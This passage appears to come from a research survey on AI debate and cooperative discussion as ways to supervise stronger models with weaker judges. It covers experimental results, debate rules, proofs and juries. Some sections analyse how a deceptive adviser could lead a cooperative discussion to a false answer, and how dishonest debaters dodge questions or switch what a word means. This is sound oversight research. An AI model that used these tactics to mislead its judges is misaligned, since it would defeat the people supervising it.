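The experiment used 620 multiple-choice questions from three expert-level tests. GPQA covers graduate science, SuperGPQA covers 285 graduate disciplines, and Humanity's Last Exam is harder than either. The researchers kept only questions on which the two advisers initially disagreed and one of them was right. In the debates, each adviser had to defend its first answer for five rounds. The judges were two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table gives average accuracy across the tests and judges.

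| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate opinions | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Better adviser's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

The judge scored 19.6% alone, but that isn't a useful comparison because it had to choose from all the options. One of the two advisers was always right, so choosing between their answers at random would score 50%. Debate did no better than that. Disagreement Resolution did better, but a supervisor who always followed Claude or Kimi would have been right slightly more often.

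A supervisor might not know which adviser is better, so the researchers repeated the test on a smaller set of questions, chosen so that each adviser was right about half the time. Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons, with an average accuracy of about 59%, compared with 42% for debate. Always following one adviser would have scored about 50%, so its discussions led the advisers towards the truth more often than away from it.

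With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the advisers reached agreement in 607 of 619 completed discussions (99% for one pair and 96% for the other). The judge accepted the agreed answer in all but two of those 607. The accuracy of Disagreement Resolution therefore depends almost entirely on how often the advisers persuade each other of the right answer. A supervisor who skipped the judge and took whatever the advisers agreed on would have got nearly the same result.

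This also explains why the advantage disappeared with better judges. For GPT-4o and Claude, Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 6.3 points on average with the weakest judge on each test, but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger judges. A more capable judge can make better use of the arguments in a debate, but that ability helps little when the judge accepts nearly every agreement.

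The results were worst on Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest test. Claude's first answer was right 63.6% of the time, but after it talked to GPT-4o, the judges were right only about 38% of the time. Since the judges nearly always accepted any answer the two advisers agreed on, the advisers must have settled on the wrong answer in roughly six discussions out of ten, even though one of them had started with the right answer. GLM and Kimi did better, at about 61%.

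All these figures would probably be lower in practice, because a supervisor can't leave out questions on which both advisers are wrong. If neither adviser had the right answer in 30% of their disagreements, and talking never led them to a new answer, the 62.1% figure would fall to about 43%.

### What a change of mind is worth as evidence

In a cooperative discussion, unlike a competitive debate, Bob loses nothing by admitting that Alice is right. How much the judge can learn from that admission depends on whether he gives up wrong answers more readily than right ones.

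Jiang and colleagues report how often each adviser made each kind of move while the two still disagreed. The rates in this table are calculated from their figures.

| Adviser | Switched in a turn when its answer was wrong | Switched in a turn when its answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% |
| GLM-4.6 | 69% | 59% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 27% |

GPT-4o switched almost every time, whether it was right or wrong, so a judge who saw it switch learned almost nothing about the question. Claude's switches weren't much more informative. Kimi's were somewhat informative. A judge who thought Kimi was equally likely to be right or wrong, and then saw it switch, should raise the probability that it had been wrong to 48/(48 + 27), or 64%.

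Although these advisers were different models, they often gave way, as the teams of identical small models had. Agreement reached this way gives the judge something closer to one opinion than two. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) likewise warns that human-like group dynamics can bias the answers models reach together.

Telling the advisers to be less agreeable didn't fix this. On 126 GPQA questions, the researchers told one adviser either to resist agreement or to seek it. In other runs, they had it send whichever of several messages its partner found most persuasive. Accuracy stayed between 67% and 71% throughout.

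### Cooperating without having to agree

Advisers can also cooperate and leave the judge to settle what they still dispute. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, tested this by having models look for mistakes in other models' work, such as a mathematics problem that doesn't meet the requirements the model writing it was given. If two models disagree about whether a response contains a mistake, they discuss it. Each tries to supply evidence that the other missed, accepts the other's correct points, and says where its own argument might fail. A program checks their quotations against the source. The judge then reads the whole discussion.

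Chen and colleagues compared this with competitive debate and with discussions aimed at consensus. In the competitive debates, models misread the requirements to suit their side and made overconfident claims. In the consensus discussions, a stronger model often gave up its correct view to agree with a weaker one, and whether a view prevailed had little to do with whether it was right.

They measured success with the F2 score, which combines the share of mistakes a method catches with the share of its alarms that are justified, weighting the first more heavily. Over ten runs of four pairings, the cooperative method scored 12 to 37 points higher than competitive debate, but only 0.6 to 2.6 points higher than consensus discussions. It beat the better of the two models working alone by 2 to 3 points in three pairings and scored 1.5 points lower in the fourth.

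The F2 score favours methods that flag many responses as mistaken. If 60% of responses contain a mistake, a judge who flagged every response would score 88 out of 100. F1 weighs missed mistakes and false alarms more evenly, and on that measure the cooperative and consensus methods scored almost the same when GPT-4o-mini worked with Llama 3.1, at 76.3 and 76.1. The judge was also the same model as one of the debaters, so the experiment gives little evidence about judges who are weaker than their advisers.

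Chen and colleagues also argue against competition on theoretical grounds. A debater who is rewarded only for winning may say the same things whether or not its answer is true. If both debaters do this, the judge learns nothing from them, so competition alone doesn't guarantee any improvement. They conclude that cooperative debate is at least as good as consensus discussion, which is at least as good as competition.

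But their ranking compares the worst outcome of competitive debate with the best outcomes of the other two. It also assumes that cooperating debaters want to inform the judge, and that a competing debater can make its claims whether or not they are true. A debater who has to point to receipt 389 can't do that. The argument shows that competition isn't enough unless the judge has something to check, which defenders of debate already accept.

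### What if an adviser is trying to deceive?

Both cooperative methods rely on the advisers to act in good faith. Jiang and colleagues assume that their advisers follow instructions and reason reliably. They say that debate and Disagreement Resolution are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model, but their figures suggest that Disagreement Resolution is more vulnerable.

Suppose Bob is deceptive and never changes his answer, while Alice is honest and starts with the right one. If she gives up right answers as rarely as Kimi did, 27% of the time in each turn, she has about a 21% chance (0.73⁵) of holding out for five turns. In the other 79% of cases, the judge sees both advisers agree on Bob's false answer and almost certainly accepts it. If Alice switches as readily as GPT-4o, Bob practically always succeeds. This assumes her rate stays the same across turns and against a dishonest partner.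 A more stubborn Alice would resist Bob better but would also be slower to correct her own mistakes.

In a debate, Alice can't give way, so the judge hears her objections to the end. The difference is even larger if both advisers are deceptive, because they can agree on a falsehood in a cooperative discussion, whereas a debate rewards each for exposing the other. This protection depends on a judge who can recognize a good objection, and the weak judges in Jiang and colleagues' experiment mostly couldn't. Cooperation requires less of the judge because it leaves most of the decision to the advisers. That is reasonable when the supervisor has independent grounds to trust them and is mainly worried about careless mistakes. But it removes the safeguard debate was meant to provide when a model may be misleading its supervisors.

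It is also unclear how to train models to cooperate, since both groups of researchers only prompted them to. Chen and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater for how much its messages reveal about the truth, but measuring that directly requires somebody who knows the truth, whereas rewards based on a judge's verdicts don't. If developers rewarded agreement instead, the models would learn to agree quickly. Rewarding them when the judge accepts their shared answer would have much the same effect, since GPT-4o-mini, as the judge, accepted 605 of 607 shared answers.

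A supervisor who uses cooperating advisers can at least ask each one for an opinion before they talk to each other. On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam where GPT-4o and Claude so often agreed on an error, judges who read two separate opinions were right about 57% of the time, 19 percentage points more than after the discussion.

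## Which rules keep an adversarial debate from stalling?

A supervisor who suspects the debaters of lying has to keep them opposed, because otherwise they could agree on a falsehood. Since neither debater will concede, the rules have to lead them to a point the judge can settle. Rules of conduct can stop a debater from dodging questions or changing what a word means. When neither debater can find the flaw in an argument, the supervisor needs a different way to score the debate.

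### Making debaters answer

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes how the OpenAI group behind the physics debates developed its rules of conduct in late 2019. The group wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. In free-form debates, even intelligent, motivated judges couldn't reliably tell who was right after spending about an hour on a debate, though they could question the debaters.

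The dishonest debaters were too good at evading questions. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question.

The group replaced free-form debate with fixed rounds. Both debaters write an argument of two to four short claims at the same time, and then both write objections to the other's argument. A debater must either concede an objection, which then becomes part of their own argument, or challenge it. If they challenge it, the next round can be about that objection alone. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate, so nobody can return to a stronger part of their case. But an honest debater can lose over one careless sentence unless they concede the objection to it in time.

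A debate needs a limit on rounds that suits the argument. Alice and Bob needed ten splits to get from 1,024 receipts to one. With a limit of five, they would stop at 32 receipts, and the judge would have to read them all or give up. Extra rounds are worth having only if they narrow the dispute. Rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts in the programming debates, though Elasky and colleagues don't conclude that rebuttals are useless in training.

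A known round limit also lets a debater save a lie for the last round, when nobody can answer it. Having both sides write at once doesn't prevent this, because both can save a lie for the end. The supervisor could instead end the debate at random. If there is always a 90% chance of another round, then whenever a debater lies, the opponent has a 90% chance of getting to answer it. But the debate over the receipts would then have a 61% chance of ending before the tenth split.

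### What an unanswered claim is worth

If the judge treats every unanswered claim as true, a debater gains by making more claims than the opponent has room to answer. But the receipts game stops working if unanswered claims get no weight. The judge can't add up 512 receipts, so Alice's subtotals would count for nothing even if Bob didn't dispute them. Offering them would only give Bob something to attack, so she would do better to state her total and refuse to explain it.

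The judge can instead consider how much time the opponent had left to expose the claim. If Bob accepts one of Alice's subtotals with nine splits left, he gives up the chance to lead the judge to a false receipt in that half. His acceptance is good evidence for the subtotal, provided he could have found a mistake in it. If no splits are left, his acceptance is not evidence, because he can no longer expose a mistake.

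Barnes and colleagues gave their judges a rougher instruction for debates that ended with no objection still in dispute. Judges should assume that the conceded objections were probably valid and that the other claims had no obvious flaws. The researchers doubted that this was quite right, because debaters decide what to dispute based on their chances of winning. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection with more than a 10% chance of succeeding.

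They also told judges to assume that at least one debater was completely honest. Under that assumption, a debater loses if the judge catches them in a lie, and anything both debaters accept is true. Looking for one lie is much easier than weighing two whole cases. The rule can reward honesty even if the assumption is false, as long as an honest debater would usually beat a dishonest one.

But early in training, both debaters will often lie, so the judge learns little about Alice's answer from catching Bob in a lie. The judge might rule against Bob and still be only about 50% confident in Alice's answer. Barnes and colleagues also worried that if a judge rewards only complete honesty, debaters have no reason to become slightly less dishonest, which could make honesty hard to learn.

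### Holding a debater to one meaning

The fixed rounds made it easier to exploit ambiguous words, because debaters had only 250 characters to explain what they meant. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "its displacement increases, so the water spills over". No single meaning of "the iceberg" supported both parts of this claim, but the debater could switch meanings depending on which part the opponent disputed. To defend the first part, the debater could say that "the iceberg" meant only the ice, which does sink lower. To defend the second, the debater could say it meant the ice and the air together.

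Cross-examination keeps debaters from changing what a claim means after it is challenged. It lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment the opponent made the claim. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. In an example adapted from Barnes and colleagues, Bob claims that there are five primes up to 10 (there are actually four), with three of them up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". Alice asks a saved copy of Bob whether the second range includes 5. If it does, Bob has counted 5 twice, and if it doesn't, the range contains only one prime, 7.

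Alice can ask several times and show the judge whichever answer helps her most. If the copies contradict each other, she can show that too. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge spends no time on it unless a debater quotes from it.

In theory, with perfect debaters, cross-examination expands the set of problems a polynomial-time judge can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in exponential time. The saved copy in effect commits Bob to every detail of an argument far too long to write down.

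However, Barnes and colleagues think the resulting game may have no equilibrium, so training might never settle. A dishonest debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent, a copy of itself, but consistent with its own saved copies. The researchers compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies and teammates lose unless they make the same move.

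Cross-examination also helps little against an argument that neither debater understands. Bob's copies can all give the same answers, and Alice still won't know which step to attack.

### Writing out the whole argument

Obfuscated arguments leave an honest debater in the same position. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) avoids the problem by making the debater write out the full argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The opponent can then examine every step and point to a false one. For example, a model that drafts a long contract would have to justify every passage, but a person would need to read only a few sentences, however long the contract was.

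They prove that the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it would take just to solve the problem, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. The drawback is that the debaters can no longer skip the parts they agree about. The method also works only when somebody could write a complete argument that people could check, given enough time.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

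In a later paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the splitting but no longer require Bob to find the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses which of his estimates to challenge.

Suppose a bridge is safe if at least two of its three supports are sound. The judge can't assess the whole bridge but can inspect one support.

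1. Alice says that the bridge is safe, and Bob gives a probability that it is. A random draw then comes up "safe" with that probability, and Alice earns a reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then offers three subclaims, one for each support, saying that it is sound.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of sound and unsound supports, which together imply a new probability that the bridge is safe. If this differs from his first probability in the direction Alice named, she earns the difference on average. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
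4. Alice picks a support and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The judge inspects it, and the result counts as 1 if it is sound and 0 if it isn't. Alice earns the gap between the result and Bob's probability if she named the right direction, and loses it otherwise.

In a larger debate, Alice would split the chosen subclaim again, until the judge could answer directly. Bob loses whatever she earns. Rewards from later stages count for more, with weights of 4/9, 2/3 and 1 in this example.

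The table shows what Alice earns on average when all three supports are sound and she is honest.

| Bob's estimates | From the random draw | From the change in Bob's estimate | From the inspection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge 100%, each support 100% | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Bridge 40%, each support 60% | 0.18 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Bridge 40%, each support 100% | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.58 |

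Bob loses least by being honest from the start. If he pretends that the bridge is probably unsafe, he loses slightly less on the random draw but more later. If he then keeps to his story, he has to understate how sound the supports are, and the inspection exposes him. If he instead tells the truth about the supports, Alice gains from the contradiction.

Now suppose a load test has shown that exactly two supports are unsound, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives the bridge no chance of being safe and each support a 1/3 chance of being sound. If Alice claims that the bridge is safe, she earns nothing from the draw, and Bob's estimates don't contradict each other. If she then challenges his estimate for one support as too low, she has a 1/3 chance of gaining 2/3 and a 2/3 chance of losing 1/3, for an average of zero. Admitting that the bridge was unsafe would have earned her 0.44.

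The same reasoning protects Bob against an argument with one false step hidden among 1,000. Under the older rules, he had to point to the false step. Now he can give each step a 99.9% chance of being true and say that exactly one is false. Unless Alice knows more than he does about where the false step is, she can't gain by challenging any of his estimates. An argument therefore no longer wins just because neither debater can find its flaw.

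Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob to a programmer reviewing code. A reviewer may not find the bug, but he can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests. If Alice's code fails in a way that neither can identify, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she won't be able to show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

The researchers prove that a suitable Bob exists and needs only moderately more computation than Alice, whatever strategy she uses. But the proof constructs him using the true answers, so it doesn't give developers a way to build him, and they have to find him through training. Bob's best estimates depend on Alice's strategy, so the researchers suggest updating him several times for every update to her.

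The amount of computation also depends heavily on *q*, the number of subclaims in each split. The bound on Bob's computation is proportional to *q* × 2^(3*q*), so going from three subclaims to ten multiplies the bound by about seven million.

The guarantee covers Alice's average reward over many questions. The score in any one debate may depend on a random draw, so the supervisor can't tell from it whether her answer was right. But if the theorem's assumptions hold, a high enough average reward after training would show that she answers nearly all questions correctly.

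### Which arguments are stable enough?

The protocol works for honest provers only if small errors in Bob's estimates can't have a large effect on the conclusion. Suppose each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε*. A split is *ρ*-stable if, for every *ε*, the chance that such errors change the conclusion is at most *ρε*.

For the bridge with three sound supports, *ρ* is 1.5, so if Bob gives each support at most a 10% chance of being unsound, he can give the bridge at most a 15% chance of being unsafe. This is because the bridge is unsafe only if at least two supports are unsound. *ρ* is 4 for the claim that most studies favour a drug when two thirds of them do, and 1,000 for a claim that depends on all of 1,000 steps holding.

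Without stability, a dishonest Bob could reject a sound argument of 1,000 steps by giving each step a 99.9% chance of being true and saying that exactly one was false. An honest Bob does the same when there really is a hidden flaw. Alice knows that every step is true, but challenging any one of them would earn her only 0.001. Bob therefore wins such debates, and an honest Alice has to find a stable argument for her answer, which may not exist.

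The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error. The July 2026 revision uses the definition given here.

### The same guarantee on every question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* handles the same class of problems with simpler rules. Its example is a claim that most of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption. If Alice says that 66 do, Bob picks one of the 66 at random, and the debate moves to that paper. If her overall claim is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob then has at least about a 26% chance of picking one of those.

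If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single mistake would overturn the majority. Bob can point out that her claim is too sensitive to errors, and she loses immediately, even if all 50 papers do support the assumption.

Before the debate, the supervisor sets a limit on *ρ*. In each round, Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and says which are true. Her answers must imply the current claim. Bob calculates *ρ* for her split and wins if it is over the limit. Otherwise, he uses the same calculation to find the probability with which he should pick each subclaim.

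If the current claim is false, the chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1/*ρ*. After *d* rounds, the chance that the judge is looking at a false statement is at least 1/*ρᵈ*. When the limit *ρ* is 4 and the debate lasts three rounds, that is 1 in 64, so running the debate 191 times gives a 95% chance of exposing a false claim at least once. If each claim were split into 99 subclaims, checking every statement at the end of three rounds would mean checking 970,299 of them.

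In this protocol, Bob only needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which of them are false or even how likely each is to be true, so an ordinary program could probably play his part. An honest Alice with a stable argument wins every run, whatever Bob does, and Bob's method works against any dishonest strategy. Honesty is therefore each debater's best strategy regardless of the opponent, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob has to adapt to Alice. The guarantee also holds for each question separately rather than on average.

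The paper also proves that no other method can do much better if people's judgment is a black box, meaning that anyone can ask people questions but nobody can analyse how they reach their answers. For example, if *ρ* is at least 4 in each of three rounds and all the final questions are different, Bob and the judge together need at least 58 answers from people to be right 95% of the time.

However, the proofs treat people's answers as correct. If the judge misjudged 1% of the final statements at random, an honest Alice would have an 85% chance of losing at least one of the 191 runs, so the supervisor couldn't take a single loss as proof that she had lied.

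Some stable arguments may not need an opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops ways for a single adviser to prove an answer that depends on many human judgments. One works when errors in any small share of those judgments would not change the answer. This method needs a description of the whole calculation at the start, whereas a debater can split claims as the debate goes on.

### How much should the judge check?

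A judge may have to read only a small part of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of a transcript that a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. For every problem that debate can efficiently decide, this number grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length. If a circuit of *s* simple logical operations can compute the answer, log₂ *s* + 3 bits are enough. For a million operations, that is about 23 bits, or less than three characters of text.

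The receipts game is efficient for a similar reason, since each split halves the number of receipts in dispute. But query complexity counts only what the judge reads, not the debaters' work in finding the disputed step. The much larger figure of 58 human answers applies when Bob has to search for the flaw.

Letting the judge choose what to check can make matters worse. In a small experiment in 2026, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three invented continents. Only the debaters could read the descriptions of the continents, but the judge could ask another model whether particular statements matched them. That model could answer yes, no or not addressed. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

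| Checks allowed | Judge as large as the debaters (70B) | Smaller judge (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

When a check led the larger judge to a wrong verdict, the answer to the check was usually misleading. For example, one check was whether a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't mention a dispute, and the checking model answered no, which made the honest debater appear to be lying. The smaller judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, and then accepted the rest of that debater's case.

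A better checking model might remove much of the first problem. The result for 20 checks comes from only 39 debates, so the true error rate could still be as high as about 9%. But people could easily make the second mistake too.

Checking receipt 389 is different because the debaters have already agreed on what follows from it. A judge who can make only one or two checks should therefore save them for statements that the debaters' answers depend on.

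### Using more than one judge

Juries can correct individual judges' mistakes when those mistakes are independent of one another. The encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* traces the mathematical case for juries to Condorcet's 1785 work on votes between two options.

A jury could make the random-sampling protocol much more practical. If three people each misjudge 1% of the final statements independently, their majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. The chance that an honest Alice loses at least one of 191 runs then falls from 85% with a single judge to about 6%.

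Shared errors reduce this benefit. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small language models as judges, gives a formula for how much the share of wrong votes varies by chance. If each of *K* judges errs with probability *e*, and *c* is the average correlation between their errors, the variance is

*e*(1 − *e*)[1 + (*K* − 1)*c*]/*K*.

With *c* = 0, the variance shrinks steadily as the jury grows. With *c* = 0.3, 101 judges have the same variance as about three independent ones, and no jury, however large, is equivalent to more than 3.3 independent judges. The paper's best three-model jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model, because the strongest models made most of the same mistakes.

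When jurors share many errors, a supervisor gains more by choosing people or models that make different mistakes than by adding more of the same kind. The supervisor needs questions with known answers to find out how the jurors' errors overlap. The supervisor could also choose the jurors after the debate so that the debaters couldn't tailor their arguments to particular jurors, though the debaters could still exploit a bias that everyone shares.

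### Stalls that remain

No known rule keeps a debate from stalling over a long, informal argument when one false step would ruin the argument and nobody can find that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the important claims fall into two groups: mathematical claims, for which debaters could write machine-checkable proofs, and claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence, for which they could use prover-estimator debate. Many of the physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano studied fit neither group, because a single false step would ruin them and they were too informal for a machine to check.

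Rules can't give the judge ideas they lack or settle moral questions that people have no agreed way to check. All these protocols require someone to split the question into parts that a person can judge, and then treat the judge's answers as true.

The lower bound in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* suggests that more elaborate rules of the same kind won't help much with unstable arguments. The best-known way around such limits in computer science requires access to the program that does the judging, and the paper describes such access to human judgment as implausible. It leaves open whether more limited knowledge of how people judge would be enough.
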